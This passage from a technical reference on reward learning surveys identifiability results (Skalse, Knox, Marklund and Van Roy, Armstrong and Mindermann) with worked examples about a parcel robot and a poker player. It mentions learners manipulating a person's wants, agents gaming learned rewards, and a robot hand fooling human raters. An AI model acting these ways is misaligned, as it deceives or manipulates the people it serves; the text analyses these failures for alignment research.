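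Skalse and colleagues prove which changes each source of data cannot detect:

| Feedback, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour that shows every optimal action | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping; redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential in all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
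| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; rewards of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |

A noisily rational teacher here picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta A(s,a)}$. The *advantage* $A(s,a)$ is how much the action changes the best achievable total (zero for an optimal action and negative for any other), and $\beta$ measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. With $\beta = 1$, a noisily rational courier in the street would go up to the porch 80 per cent of the time. This probability is the same under both columns of the parcel table, so watching her cannot distinguish between them.

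Comparisons of trajectory fragments can distinguish the true reward from the shaped one. When the teacher compares a single step of handing over with a single step of waiting, she prefers the handover 99.8 per cent of the time if her reward is the true one, but only 5 per cent if it is the shaped one. Comparisons of whole trajectories don't reveal this difference because every potential except the first has cancelled by the end.

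Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones because the rate of mistakes depends on how far apart the options are. If a teacher who follows the Bradley-Terry formula ranks the handover route above the gate 80 per cent of the time, the learner can infer that the totals differ by 1.4. A teacher who never errs would rank it higher every time, whatever the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that inferring the difference from noise works only with infinite data and noise of exactly the assumed form. A learner that did not know $\beta$ could not distinguish a teacher whose rewards are twice as large from one who is twice as reliable, but this particular confusion is harmless because scaling the rewards never changes the best policy.

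Most of these sources provide enough information to compute an optimal policy if the robot works in the environment where it learned. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which in some environments do not provide enough information to determine an optimal policy.

Optimal behaviour passes too, but it doesn't show how the suboptimal options rank. A perfect courier always takes the porch route, whether the gate is worth 5.3 or −1,000 to her. If the robot never fully learns to climb the porch steps, it has to choose among the remaining options without knowing which she prefers. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse proves that noisily rational behaviour determines the ranking of all policies, whereas optimal behaviour generally does not. He also proves that optimal demonstrations are not enough even to find the optimal policies if the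 teacher does not always show every optimal action. For example, a courier who always turns left may be indifferent between two routes or may have a reason to avoid the one on the right.

### When the environment changes

The robot may learn in one place and work in another. Suppose the true reward is 10 if the resident takes the parcel and 2 if the neighbour does, and a second reward function swaps the two numbers. Where the robot learned, each of them opens the door half the time, so the same policy is optimal under both rewards. In a new district, the resident opens the door nine times in ten. The average reward for a handover is now 9.2 under the true reward and 2.8 under the swapped one. After discounting, the porch route is worth about 8.3 under the true reward and 2.5 under the swapped one, while the gate is worth 4 under either. A robot with the swapped reward therefore leaves the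 parcel at the gate when it should ring the bell.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose redistributing reward does not change the data a source produces. Then, for any true reward, we can choose any expected rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed and find a reward function that produces them while fitting all the training data. Observing the teacher in the old environment therefore guarantees nothing about those actions.

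*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that any change in the dynamics, however small and even for a single action, is enough for the surviving rewards to lie as far apart as possible on a distance scale from 0 to 1. In the parcel example, a reward of $6-k$ for the resident and $6+k$ for the neighbour averages 6 for every $k$ when each opens half the time. If the resident opens 51 per cent of the time, the average is $6-0.02k$, which is −14 when $k$ is 1,000.

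These worst-case results show that a bad rival exists, not that a learner would choose it. A learner whose prior favours moderate rewards would give little weight to $k = 1{,}000$. But this protection comes from the prior, which does not help against the swapped rewards of 2 and 10, because they are as moderate as the true ones.

Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping can cause the problem instead. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped column of the parcel table as rewards for actions, and someone blocks the path to the porch, so that a robot that tries it stays in the street. The learned reward gives 9 for every failed attempt, so the robot does best by trying forever, for a total of 90, even though using the gate would earn more true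 reward.

Changing the discount factor can also make harmless shaping harmful. With a discount factor of 0.5, the true reward gives 4 for the gate and 3 for the porch route. The shaped reward, built for a factor of 0.9, gives 4 for the gate, 7 for going up and handing the parcel over, and 8 for standing on the porch forever. The thesis proves that if actions have some influence on where the learner ends up, a source that can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions can't guarantee the right policy under a different discount factor.

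### Does the teacher add up rewards?

The comparisons so far came from a teacher who adds up the rewards in each segment of behaviour. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors doubt that people judge this way, and describe two short segments of driving. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the total reward and the coming crash has not lowered it yet, so a teacher who only adds up rewards prefers the first segment, while most people would presumably prefer the second.

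The paper's alternative is that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best expected total from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best expected total after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a segment $\sigma$, and the probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$, are

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1)-\text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}.$$

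Regret is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. It depends on the quality of the decision, so a bad choice such as buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even when the ticket wins.

Knox and his co-authors then prove that comparisons by summed reward can leave the optimal policies undetermined in three circumstances. One is when the teacher makes no mistakes. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a gamble wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a teacher who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. If she sometimes made mistakes, their frequency would reveal the difference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she would mistakenly prefer safety to winning about 17 times in a million if the prize is 11 and 123 times in a million if it is 9, so a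 learner would need a vast number of comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

The failure can occur even in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can quit at once for a reward of −4 or take two steps to the exit. If each step gives −1, the agent should walk to the exit, but if each gives −3, it should quit. A perfect teacher who compares single steps gives the same answers in both cases, because −1 and −3 are both better than −4.

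Perhaps the most practical failure comes from adding a constant to the reward for every step. In a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal, an agent three squares away earns −3 by the direct route and −5 by a five-step detour. Adding 2 to every step changes these totals to +3 and +5, and an agent that never reaches the goal earns more and more, so the best policy changes from reaching the goal to avoiding it. Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal this change, because both totals shift by the same amount. Two-step segments that earned −2 and −1 before now earn +2 and +3, and the teacher still prefers the better one 73 per cent of the time.

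In the example at the start of this reference, adding 5 to every answer's reward was harmless because each answer counted as one step. Adding a constant $c$ to every step is also harmless in a task that never ends, because it is the same as shaping with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. When episodes can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, so adding the constant no longer counts as shaping. In the paper's experiments on grids with a goal, learning from summed reward performed catastrophically without a workaround for this problem, with both simulated and human preferences.

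Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every possible step. Their result leaves no unknown constant because the fragments can differ in length, and one can even be empty. A teacher who compares a single step with doing nothing prefers the step 27 per cent of the time if its reward is −1 and 73 per cent of the time if its reward is 1. Whether the reward is identifiable thus depends on which fragments the teacher compares.

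The remaining failure arises when segments are one step long and the learner does not know the discount factor $\gamma$. Comparisons of single steps do not depend on how the teacher weighs later rewards. With the true rewards of the parcel table, the robot should go to the porch if $\gamma$ is 0.9 and use the gate if it is 0.5, but the comparisons are the same in both cases. Fine-tuning of language models usually relies on one-step segments. The discount factor makes no difference if the step is a whole answer and nothing follows it, but it might matter in a long conversation.

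### What regret reveals, and what it assumes

Modeling preferences by regret avoids all three problems. The theorem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* assumes that the learner sees every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often, and that the teacher prefers the segment with lower regret more than half the time and chooses each equally often when the regrets are equal. The learner searches all reward functions and discount factors for a combination that reproduces the teacher's answers.

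Any reward that reproduces the answers must rank all segments in the same order as the true reward. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret, and these contain only optimal actions. They therefore identify the optimal actions in each state, which determines the set of optimal policies. This proof works with or without noise.

The theorem guarantees only that these comparisons identify the set of optimal policies, not the reward itself, so they can leave the reward as ambiguous as perfect demonstrations do. It also assumes that the teacher can tell an optimal segment from a suboptimal one. The paper concedes that this is less likely in areas where the teacher has little expertise, which is often where people want a learner's help.

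Evidence from real people supports regret as a description of how they form preferences, at least on a small task. Knox and his co-authors recruited people online to compare segments of a delivery game in which an agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep. Regret predicted their preferences better than summed reward did, and learning with the regret model produced policies that performed better under the game's true reward. But the game used a simple grid, where the best behavior is much easier to work out than in most tasks people would give an AI system.

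### Comparisons that include hopes for the future

A teacher may judge a trajectory by what she expects to happen after it, and her expectation may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, with a penalty of 1 per step. One trajectory takes a step to the left edge of the grid, and another takes two steps towards the treasure. If the teacher believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, she prefers the step to the left edge. Suppose she is mistaken and the learner knows how the grid works. If the learner interprets her choice by regret, it assumes that she knows this too, and so it infers that there is a large reward on the left.

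Marklund and Van Roy propose that people score a partial trajectory by the reward so far plus what they expect to follow:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

The function $V$ is the teacher's estimate of future reward from the last state, and it may be wrong. The learner fits $r$ and $V$ together. In the treasure example, it can attribute her choice to a high $V$ at the left edge and still place the reward at the treasure. Similarly, a chess player may prefer positions in which he has captured the queen only because he expects to win from them.

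Their *Alignment Theorem* gives conditions under which the two parts can be separated. It assumes that some reward function represents the teacher's preferences among endless trajectories and gambles over them. It also assumes that she prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when she would prefer the endless continuation she imagines for it. The future she imagines may be wrong, but where it starts must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Under these conditions, some pair $(r,V)$ reproduces all her comparisons, and in any pair that does, $r$ represents her preferences among endless trajectories. Her beliefs affect $V$ and add a constant to $r$, which doesn't change the preferences $r$ represents because no trajectory ends.

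In a simulation, two artificial teachers wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger expectations about the future slowed learning, while comparing trajectories that ended in the same state sped it up, because $V$ then cancels. The teachers followed the assumed formula exactly, so the simulation shows that the method can work in principle but not that people answer this way.

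The formula also includes summed reward as the case in which $V$ is zero everywhere, so a learner that uses it loses nothing if the teacher only adds up rewards. It also works if she judges by regret and her beliefs are correct, but if her beliefs are false, none of the three formulas reliably recovers her goals.

The riskier mistake is to assume that the teacher compares only summed rewards when she also considers where each trajectory leads. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, one action earns 0 and leads to a state she values at 1, while another earns 0.5 and leads to a state she values at −1. Adding reward and state value gives 1 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so she usually chooses the first. If the data contain enough such comparisons, a learner that ignores her expectations wrongly assigns the first action the higher reward.

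*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example where this leads to the worst possible result. The environment has a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount $M$. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it spends a long time before it can try again. If $M$ is 20 and a round trip takes about a hundred steps, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is only 1, because the teacher likes to see the agent there. Staying there forever then earns 1 per step under the learned reward but loses 1 per step under the true reward.

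They prove that a learner which assumes summed reward makes this mistake if the teacher compares single moves from the same state and looks ahead as in the formula above. The learner then mistakes her $V$ for $r$. With longer segments, it learns a mixture of $V$ and $r$, which can still cause the failure. The example is artificial, but a similar thing has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of fetching a key. Potential shaping would not have caused this, because it takes back the credit for a state when the agent leaves and penalizes staying there.

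### Choosing a formula is choosing an interpretation

Summed reward, regret, and reward plus expectations are three hypotheses about how to interpret a person's comparisons. A learner that uses one of them treats it as certain, even though the comparisons sometimes cannot show which is right.

Marklund and Van Roy observe that choices based on regret are identical to choices based on summed reward with advantages in place of rewards. In the parcel example, one teacher might judge by regret and have the true rewards of 4 for leaving the parcel at the gate, 0 for going up to the porch, 0 for waiting and 6 for handing it over. Another might add up rewards of −1.4, 0, −0.6 and 0 for the same actions, which are their advantages under the true rewards. The two teachers are then observationally equivalent in that environment, whatever segments they compare. The ambiguity is harmless there because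 the porch route is best for both.

Now suppose a dog in the garden turns the robot back to the street nine times out of ten. For the teacher who judges by regret, trying until the robot gets through is worth about 2.8 and leaving the parcel at the gate is worth 4, so the robot should leave it at the gate. For the teacher who adds up rewards, each attempt carries no penalty and leaving the parcel at the gate still carries a penalty of 1.4, so the robot should keep trying. Comparisons made before the dog arrived cannot show which teacher the robot has. Unless someone has trained the teacher to answer by a particular formula, the developer's choice of formula for interpreting her comparisons determines whether the robot keeps trying or leaves the parcel at the gate.

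## When the teacher's rationality is unknown

A developer who did not want to choose a formula could have the learner infer how the teacher makes decisions as well as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour cannot determine both. If the learner assumes nothing about how rational the teacher is, even complete knowledge of what she does leaves every reward function possible. Favouring simple explanations does not help either.

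A hand of poker illustrates the problem. Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob, and the five shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. She holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only with the other two tens, which is one of the 990 pairs of cards he might hold, but he has been playing this hand very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

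Alice may want money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, and have concluded from his behavior that he has the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but Alice is acting rationally in either case.

Anyone who knew Alice could probably find out whether she wanted Bob or his money. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that it would help to see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she confesses to her closest friends, and what she does after glimpsing his cards. But he argues that these observations help only because we already assume a great deal about how people work. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and still act exactly as a money-lover would in every situation, taking his chips whenever she can, ignoring his flirting and telling her friends that she is in it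 for the money. We would hardly call this Alice human, but her behaviour doesn't contradict the claim that she wants Bob.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

The argument begins with a teacher model, which is a pair $(p,R)$ of a planner and a reward function. The teacher's reward function $R$ gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. Her *planner* $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes, and it serves as an interpretation hypothesis.

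The next premise is that the learner sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as favourable to the learner as possible by supposing that it knows the environment and the teacher's policy perfectly. It can already predict what she would do in every state, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. A state can include the whole history, and answering a question is an action, so the policy also covers what she would say if asked what she wanted.

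A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the teacher's behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces her policy. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that makes the pair compatible. They prove this simply by choosing the planner that produces that policy for every reward function. Behaviour can therefore rule out combinations of a planner and a reward function, but never a reward function on its own.

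To see what this permits, suppose Alice only ever faces three situations. She calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one, except that she also calls with a weak hand when Bob has taunted her. A friend would say that she wants money and can't resist a taunt. The friend's explanation is the first of these five, all of which predict the same behaviour:

| Planner | Reward | What a learner playing in Alice's place would do |
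|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward, but always calls after a taunt | Money won | Call with strong hands and fold weak ones |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Copy Alice, including her calls after a taunt |
| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Never do what Alice does |
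| Takes the action with the lowest reward, but always calls after a taunt | Money lost | Fold strong hands and call with weak ones |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle combinations *degenerate* and show how to construct them for any policy $\pi$. The first pairs the fully rational planner with a reward fitted to the teacher's behaviour, $R_\pi$, which is 1 when $a=\pi(s)$ and 0 otherwise. This planner always takes the action with the highest reward, so it reproduces $\pi$, and every apparent mistake is interpreted as something the teacher wanted. The second pairs the *indifferent* planner $p_\pi$, which follows $\pi$ whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere. The third pairs the perverse planner, which minimises its reward, with $-R_\pi$, and this also reproduces $\pi$.

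The friend's explanation has a mirror image too. If we define the reverse of a planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$, then

$$(-p)(-R)=p\big(-(-R)\big)=p(R)=\pi.$$

If Alice wants to lose money but her mistakes exactly reverse that goal, the two reversals cancel and she plays every hand as before. This explanation is more troubling than the degenerate combinations because a learner that accepted it would actively try to lose her money.

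Watching the teacher in new environments, as Amin and Singh proposed for an optimal agent, does not resolve this ambiguity, because the teacher's planner can be perverse in those environments too. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore count it as a third kind of ambiguity, besides the experimental and representational kinds.

A 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that whatever policy a learner follows, some reward function makes its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose a learner must choose between two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1, and has no idea which is which. If it always presses the same one, its regret may be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it gets 0 on average, so its expected regret is 1 whichever button is better, and no policy can guarantee less.

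In probabilistic terms, the learner needs to know how likely the behaviour is given the reward, which is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

This average is undefined without the prior $P(p)$, which cannot be inferred from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that statements about how things are cannot imply how they ought to be without a further premise.

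The same ambiguity arises when a person has been manipulated. If a customer buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, she may now truly want it, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. Both explanations predict the purchase. Even a learner that assigns the first explanation a very low probability may have a reason to manipulate her, because it can choose what to make her want. Suppose leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original wishes, and manipulating her would reduce that to 9.5. If the new wish counts as truly hers, satisfying it is worth 100. With a 1 per cent probability that it counts, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. This is more than 10, so a learner that maximises expected value would manipulate her.

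### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Theorems of this kind, called "no free lunch" theorems, usually pose little problem once we assume that simpler hypotheses are more probable. The same assumption lets us dismiss the invisible angels, so it is natural to try it on planners too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity* $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

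They prove that the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, gives the teacher's policy. A few more turn this policy into a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero. The result is a program for a degenerate pair that is only slightly longer than the one we started with. If $c$ is the length of these additions, then

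$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(p,R)+c\quad\text{for every compatible pair }(p,R).$$

The same construction works for the fitted reward and its reversal. It also shows that the mirror image of any pair differs from the original in complexity by at most $c$, since a program only has to negate both halves.

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the additions are short. A language could be rigged so that the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. They also treat a planner purely as a table of inputs and outputs, so how it produces the outputs makes no difference.

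The results also allow some difference in complexity, which may matter more than it seems. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program length. If Alice's friend's explanation were ten bits shorter than its mirror image, the learner would start with odds of 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and no behaviour would change them. The theorem does not rule this out, but it gives no reason to expect it. In a language whose basic instruction is to minimise a cost, the mirror image might well be shorter.

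Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. A measure that penalises slow programs counts against the fitted reward, because a straightforward planner has to work out Alice's choice again for every action it considers, but not against the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, does not help, since each degenerate pair has at least one half that is as simple as possible. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes the pure degenerate pairs, but still allows a hybrid that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the fitted reward in others.

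None of this shows that a simplicity prior favours the degenerate pairs over the intended one. That would require the intended pair to be substantially more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture. Their main reason is that the intended pair contains a detailed description of human error. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to specify to what extent each price was a mistake. The fitted reward instead implies that nobody ever makes a mistake, which takes very little space to write down.

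People also disagree about how to explain behaviour and what counts as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. If these judgements depend on who makes them and when, they contain information that is not in the behaviour.

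But a complex pair may still be the simplest explanation of complex behaviour. If people really do have wants and pursue them imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain both the wants and the imperfect planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would have to compute the intended pair and then convert it into the degenerate form. The same seems true in physics. We could describe the history of the universe with trivial initial conditions and a "law" that lists every event, but the shortest way to generate that list is probably to use the real laws.

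One reply is that physicists mainly want to predict events, which a learner with the full policy can already do. The learner also needs the map of errors. A program that gives both the behaviour and the map can be as short as one that gives the behaviour alone only if there is a simple way to derive the map from the behaviour. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long looked for one without success. This is some evidence for the conjecture, but not very strong, because they have not found a short program for human behaviour either. It is also far from certain that a brain contains anything that divides neatly into a planner and a reward. The conjecture is plausible but unproven. The result about mirror images does not depend on it, and is enough to show that simplicity alone is a poor guide to what Alice wants.

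### Is the mirror image a possible person?

A reader called Veedrac objected that Armstrong had proved something about mathematical functions, not about people. Even if simplicity cannot separate a pair from its mirror image, it might still separate a person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who pursues a bad outcome so perversely that the good one results, because a brain has a history and a structure. If Alice really wanted to lose money, her brain would presumably need one mechanism to represent that goal and another to turn it reliably into its opposite, and it is hard to see how evolution or learning would have produced the second.

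Armstrong replies in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* that having a certain preference is an interpretation an observer chooses for some purpose, rather than a fact about the person. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works well on a chess opponent, and we can check the prediction against the opponent's next move. But a learner meant to satisfy someone's preferences has a different purpose, and successful prediction doesn't test whether an interpretation serves it. In Armstrong's view, a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

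Veedrac answered by comparing preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither choice is much simpler than the other. A machine that maximised the number might therefore freeze us instead of warming us. Some things are still hotter than others. By the same reasoning, the existence of many compatible reward functions shows only that a person's preferences can be modelled in many ways, not that the person has none.

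Veedrac's logic is right, because a fact may exist even if a certain kind of data cannot reveal it. However, the direction of heat flow shows which of two things is hotter without any temperature scale, and it is unclear what would play the same role for wanting. Veedrac suggests that liking something is an emotional state, which an observer who fully understood minds could recognise. Armstrong doubts that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in us. On either view, a learner that sees only behaviour is stuck. It must be given the right stance if preferences are a stance, or have some way to find out about the mind if they are facts about it.

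### Assumptions that come from outside the data

People can often tell what others want without much trouble, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation and that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. For example, most of us assume that being drunk makes people reason worse, not that it finally lets them do what they want.

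In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong suggests that these assumptions come from our evolved machinery for empathy. We understand other people by assuming they are like us, which also helps us predict them because they are. Our ancestors applied the same machinery to the weather and attributed it to angry gods. "Thor is angry" seems like a simple explanation of thunder to a human, but it is far more complex than electromagnetism to anything that has to build a mind from scratch. Similarly, Alice's weakness for taunts is simple to us but may be very complicated to a learner without this machinery.

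Armstrong proposes getting the assumptions from people and building them into the learner. He describes learning human values as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Finding out what Alice wants reveals nothing about what Bob wants, but a learner that knew how people interpret each other could use the same method on both. In the discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he goes further, saying that the way people model each other's values is part of the definition of those values.

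A commenter there objected that this only moves the problem. The learner would have to find out how people infer each other's preferences by observing their judgements, which are also behaviour. If I think you want one thing, but would conclude on reflection that you want another, a learner that copies my present judgement gets your preferences wrong. To correct it, the learner would have to know how my thinking is limited, which it could not infer from behaviour. Methods for inferring preferences are therefore just as unidentifiable as the preferences themselves.

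Armstrong agreed that extracting the assumptions is no easier than extracting preferences, but he thought both were possible. People often imagine a situation and label some outcomes in it as better than others, and he proposed constructing their preferences from these imagined situations and labels. A learner would have to look for them inside the brain. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to learners that know the teacher's policy and nothing about how she arrives at it.

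Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with two short programs for Alice in the poker story. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance of winning from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in the hand described above, but anyone who reads the programs can see that Alice is trying to win in the first and lose in the second. This interpretation depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest, and neurons have no such labels.

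The commenter raised a related worry about brains. When I imagine what you are thinking, my brain presumably contains a small model of you that includes your labels of better and worse, and the learner must not mistake those labels for mine. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to say that present methods are not good enough for the task and are not improving very fast, but still said this approach to learning values seemed the most promising.

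The objection seems right about any method that treats people's judgements as behaviour. Looking inside the brain avoids the theorem, but it still requires assuming that labelling an outcome "better" means wanting it. That assumption is much weaker than full rationality, and most people would accept it for ordinary cases. It might fail when people disagree with their own first reactions, as a dieter might when looking at a cake.

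### Two rational people who want different things

Ties can remain even if every teacher is perfectly rational. Consider another Alice and Bob, who give money to charity. Alice is not sure what she ought to value. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that only humans matter and a 30 per cent chance that animals matter too. Bob has no such doubts, and simply gives the two points of view weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose they are choosing between a hospital and an animal shelter:

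| | If only humans matter | If animals matter too | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Shelter | 0 | 9 | 2.7 |

Alice and Bob both give to the hospital and would agree about every other donation. Suppose a learner found out that animals do matter, by standards that Alice would accept if she knew more. To help Alice, it should then support the shelter, but it should keep supporting the hospital for Bob, whose wishes have not changed. Even though both of them maximise perfectly, their behaviour does not show which kind of person the learner is dealing with.

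Unlike Bob, Alice has a reason to read moral philosophy, and a good argument would change her donations but not his. The tie is complete only while neither of them can get any relevant information. A learner that had such information could tell Alice and see what she did. It might also learn enough from her other behaviour about how her mind works to predict her reaction. So this tie is much easier to break than the one between Alice the poker player and her mirror image, as long as the learner can explain what it has found and Alice can follow the explanation.

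Demski objects that Savage's theorem needs choices nobody ever faces, and this objection does not depend on irrationality either. It also applies to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, in which the agent ranks gambles. To find out how much Alice values her present job compared with the best and the worst imaginable life, we would need the exact odds at which she would give up the job for a gamble between those two lives. No one will ever offer her such a gamble. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski concludes more generally that what people prefer in their actual circumstances reveals little about what they would prefer in very different ones. He considers Armstrong's result one of many possible arguments for non-identifiability, but a particularly interesting one because assumptions about simplicity cannot remove the non-identifiability.

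### A teacher who is still learning

Developers can make an assumption weaker than perfect rationality, such as that the teacher makes mistakes now but will eventually stop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies this case, with the human as the learning agent. For example, someone might try various kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. She finds out how good each choice was after making it, but the recommender system sees only her choices and has to infer her reward function from them.

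In one version of the model, the teacher has *no regret* in the long run. Her regret is the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the best film, and it grows more slowly than the number of films, so her average loss per film approaches zero. The learner can then do well by guessing that she likes only the kind of film she chose last. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 and she has missed a total of 100 over 10,000 films, choices based on these guesses will have missed at most 101. When the best choice depends on the situation, the learner copies her last choice in the same situation, and the total missed is at most hers plus the number of situations.

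But the learner can't use this method to find out her second choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can recover the full reward function of every teacher of this kind. Suppose there are four kinds of film and she watches thrillers every evening. She may enjoy only thrillers, with rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), or she may like all four equally, with rewards of (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Choosing thrillers leaves her with no regret in either case, so on every evening, however long the learner has watched, it must be badly wrong about at least one of these two teachers. As with the perfect courier, this error does no harm until the best option is unavailable.

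In the other version the teacher is noisily rational. She picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R(a)}$, where $\hat R$ is her current estimate of its reward. Her estimates approach the true rewards over time. The learner can infer differences in reward from how often she picks each option. If she watches thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, and $\beta$ is 1, the learner infers that a thriller is worth 0.69 more to her than a comedy, and a comedy 1.10 more than a documentary. Early on, the learner's estimates include the teacher's errors. If the sum of those errors grows no faster than the square root of the number of films, the learner's average error also approaches zero, and most of what remains comes from the randomness of her choices rather than her inexperience.

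This positive result has practical limits. The learner has to know $\beta$ and cannot begin until the teacher has tried every option. The guarantee also loosens in proportion to how rarely the teacher picks her least frequent option. If that option is a documentary, the guarantee is a hundred times looser when she watches one every thousand evenings than when she watches one every ten. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open two conjectures about a different measure of error, which compares the choice probabilities implied by the guessed and true rewards. They also concede that their model does not capture the limits of human thinking, since even the noisy teacher eventually knows every reward exactly.

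Both versions assume that practice brings the teacher closer to what she wants, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This excludes the perverse planner, because someone who wanted to lose money would get better at losing it. It also excludes permanent biases, such as a weakness for taunts that persists through a lifetime of poker. The assumption requires that the teacher can tell how well each choice turned out. That is reasonable for films, because she usually knows whether she enjoyed one, but less so for medicine, where a patient may feel better after taking a useless pill and keep taking it for years.

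## When the teacher's beliefs are unknown

A teacher can reason correctly and still mislead a learner, because she judges what she believes has happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Their feedback reflected a preference for grasping, but the learner attributed it to placing the hand in front of the ball. Given the viewers' beliefs, the learner could have attributed the feedback to grasping instead.

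### Judging a log

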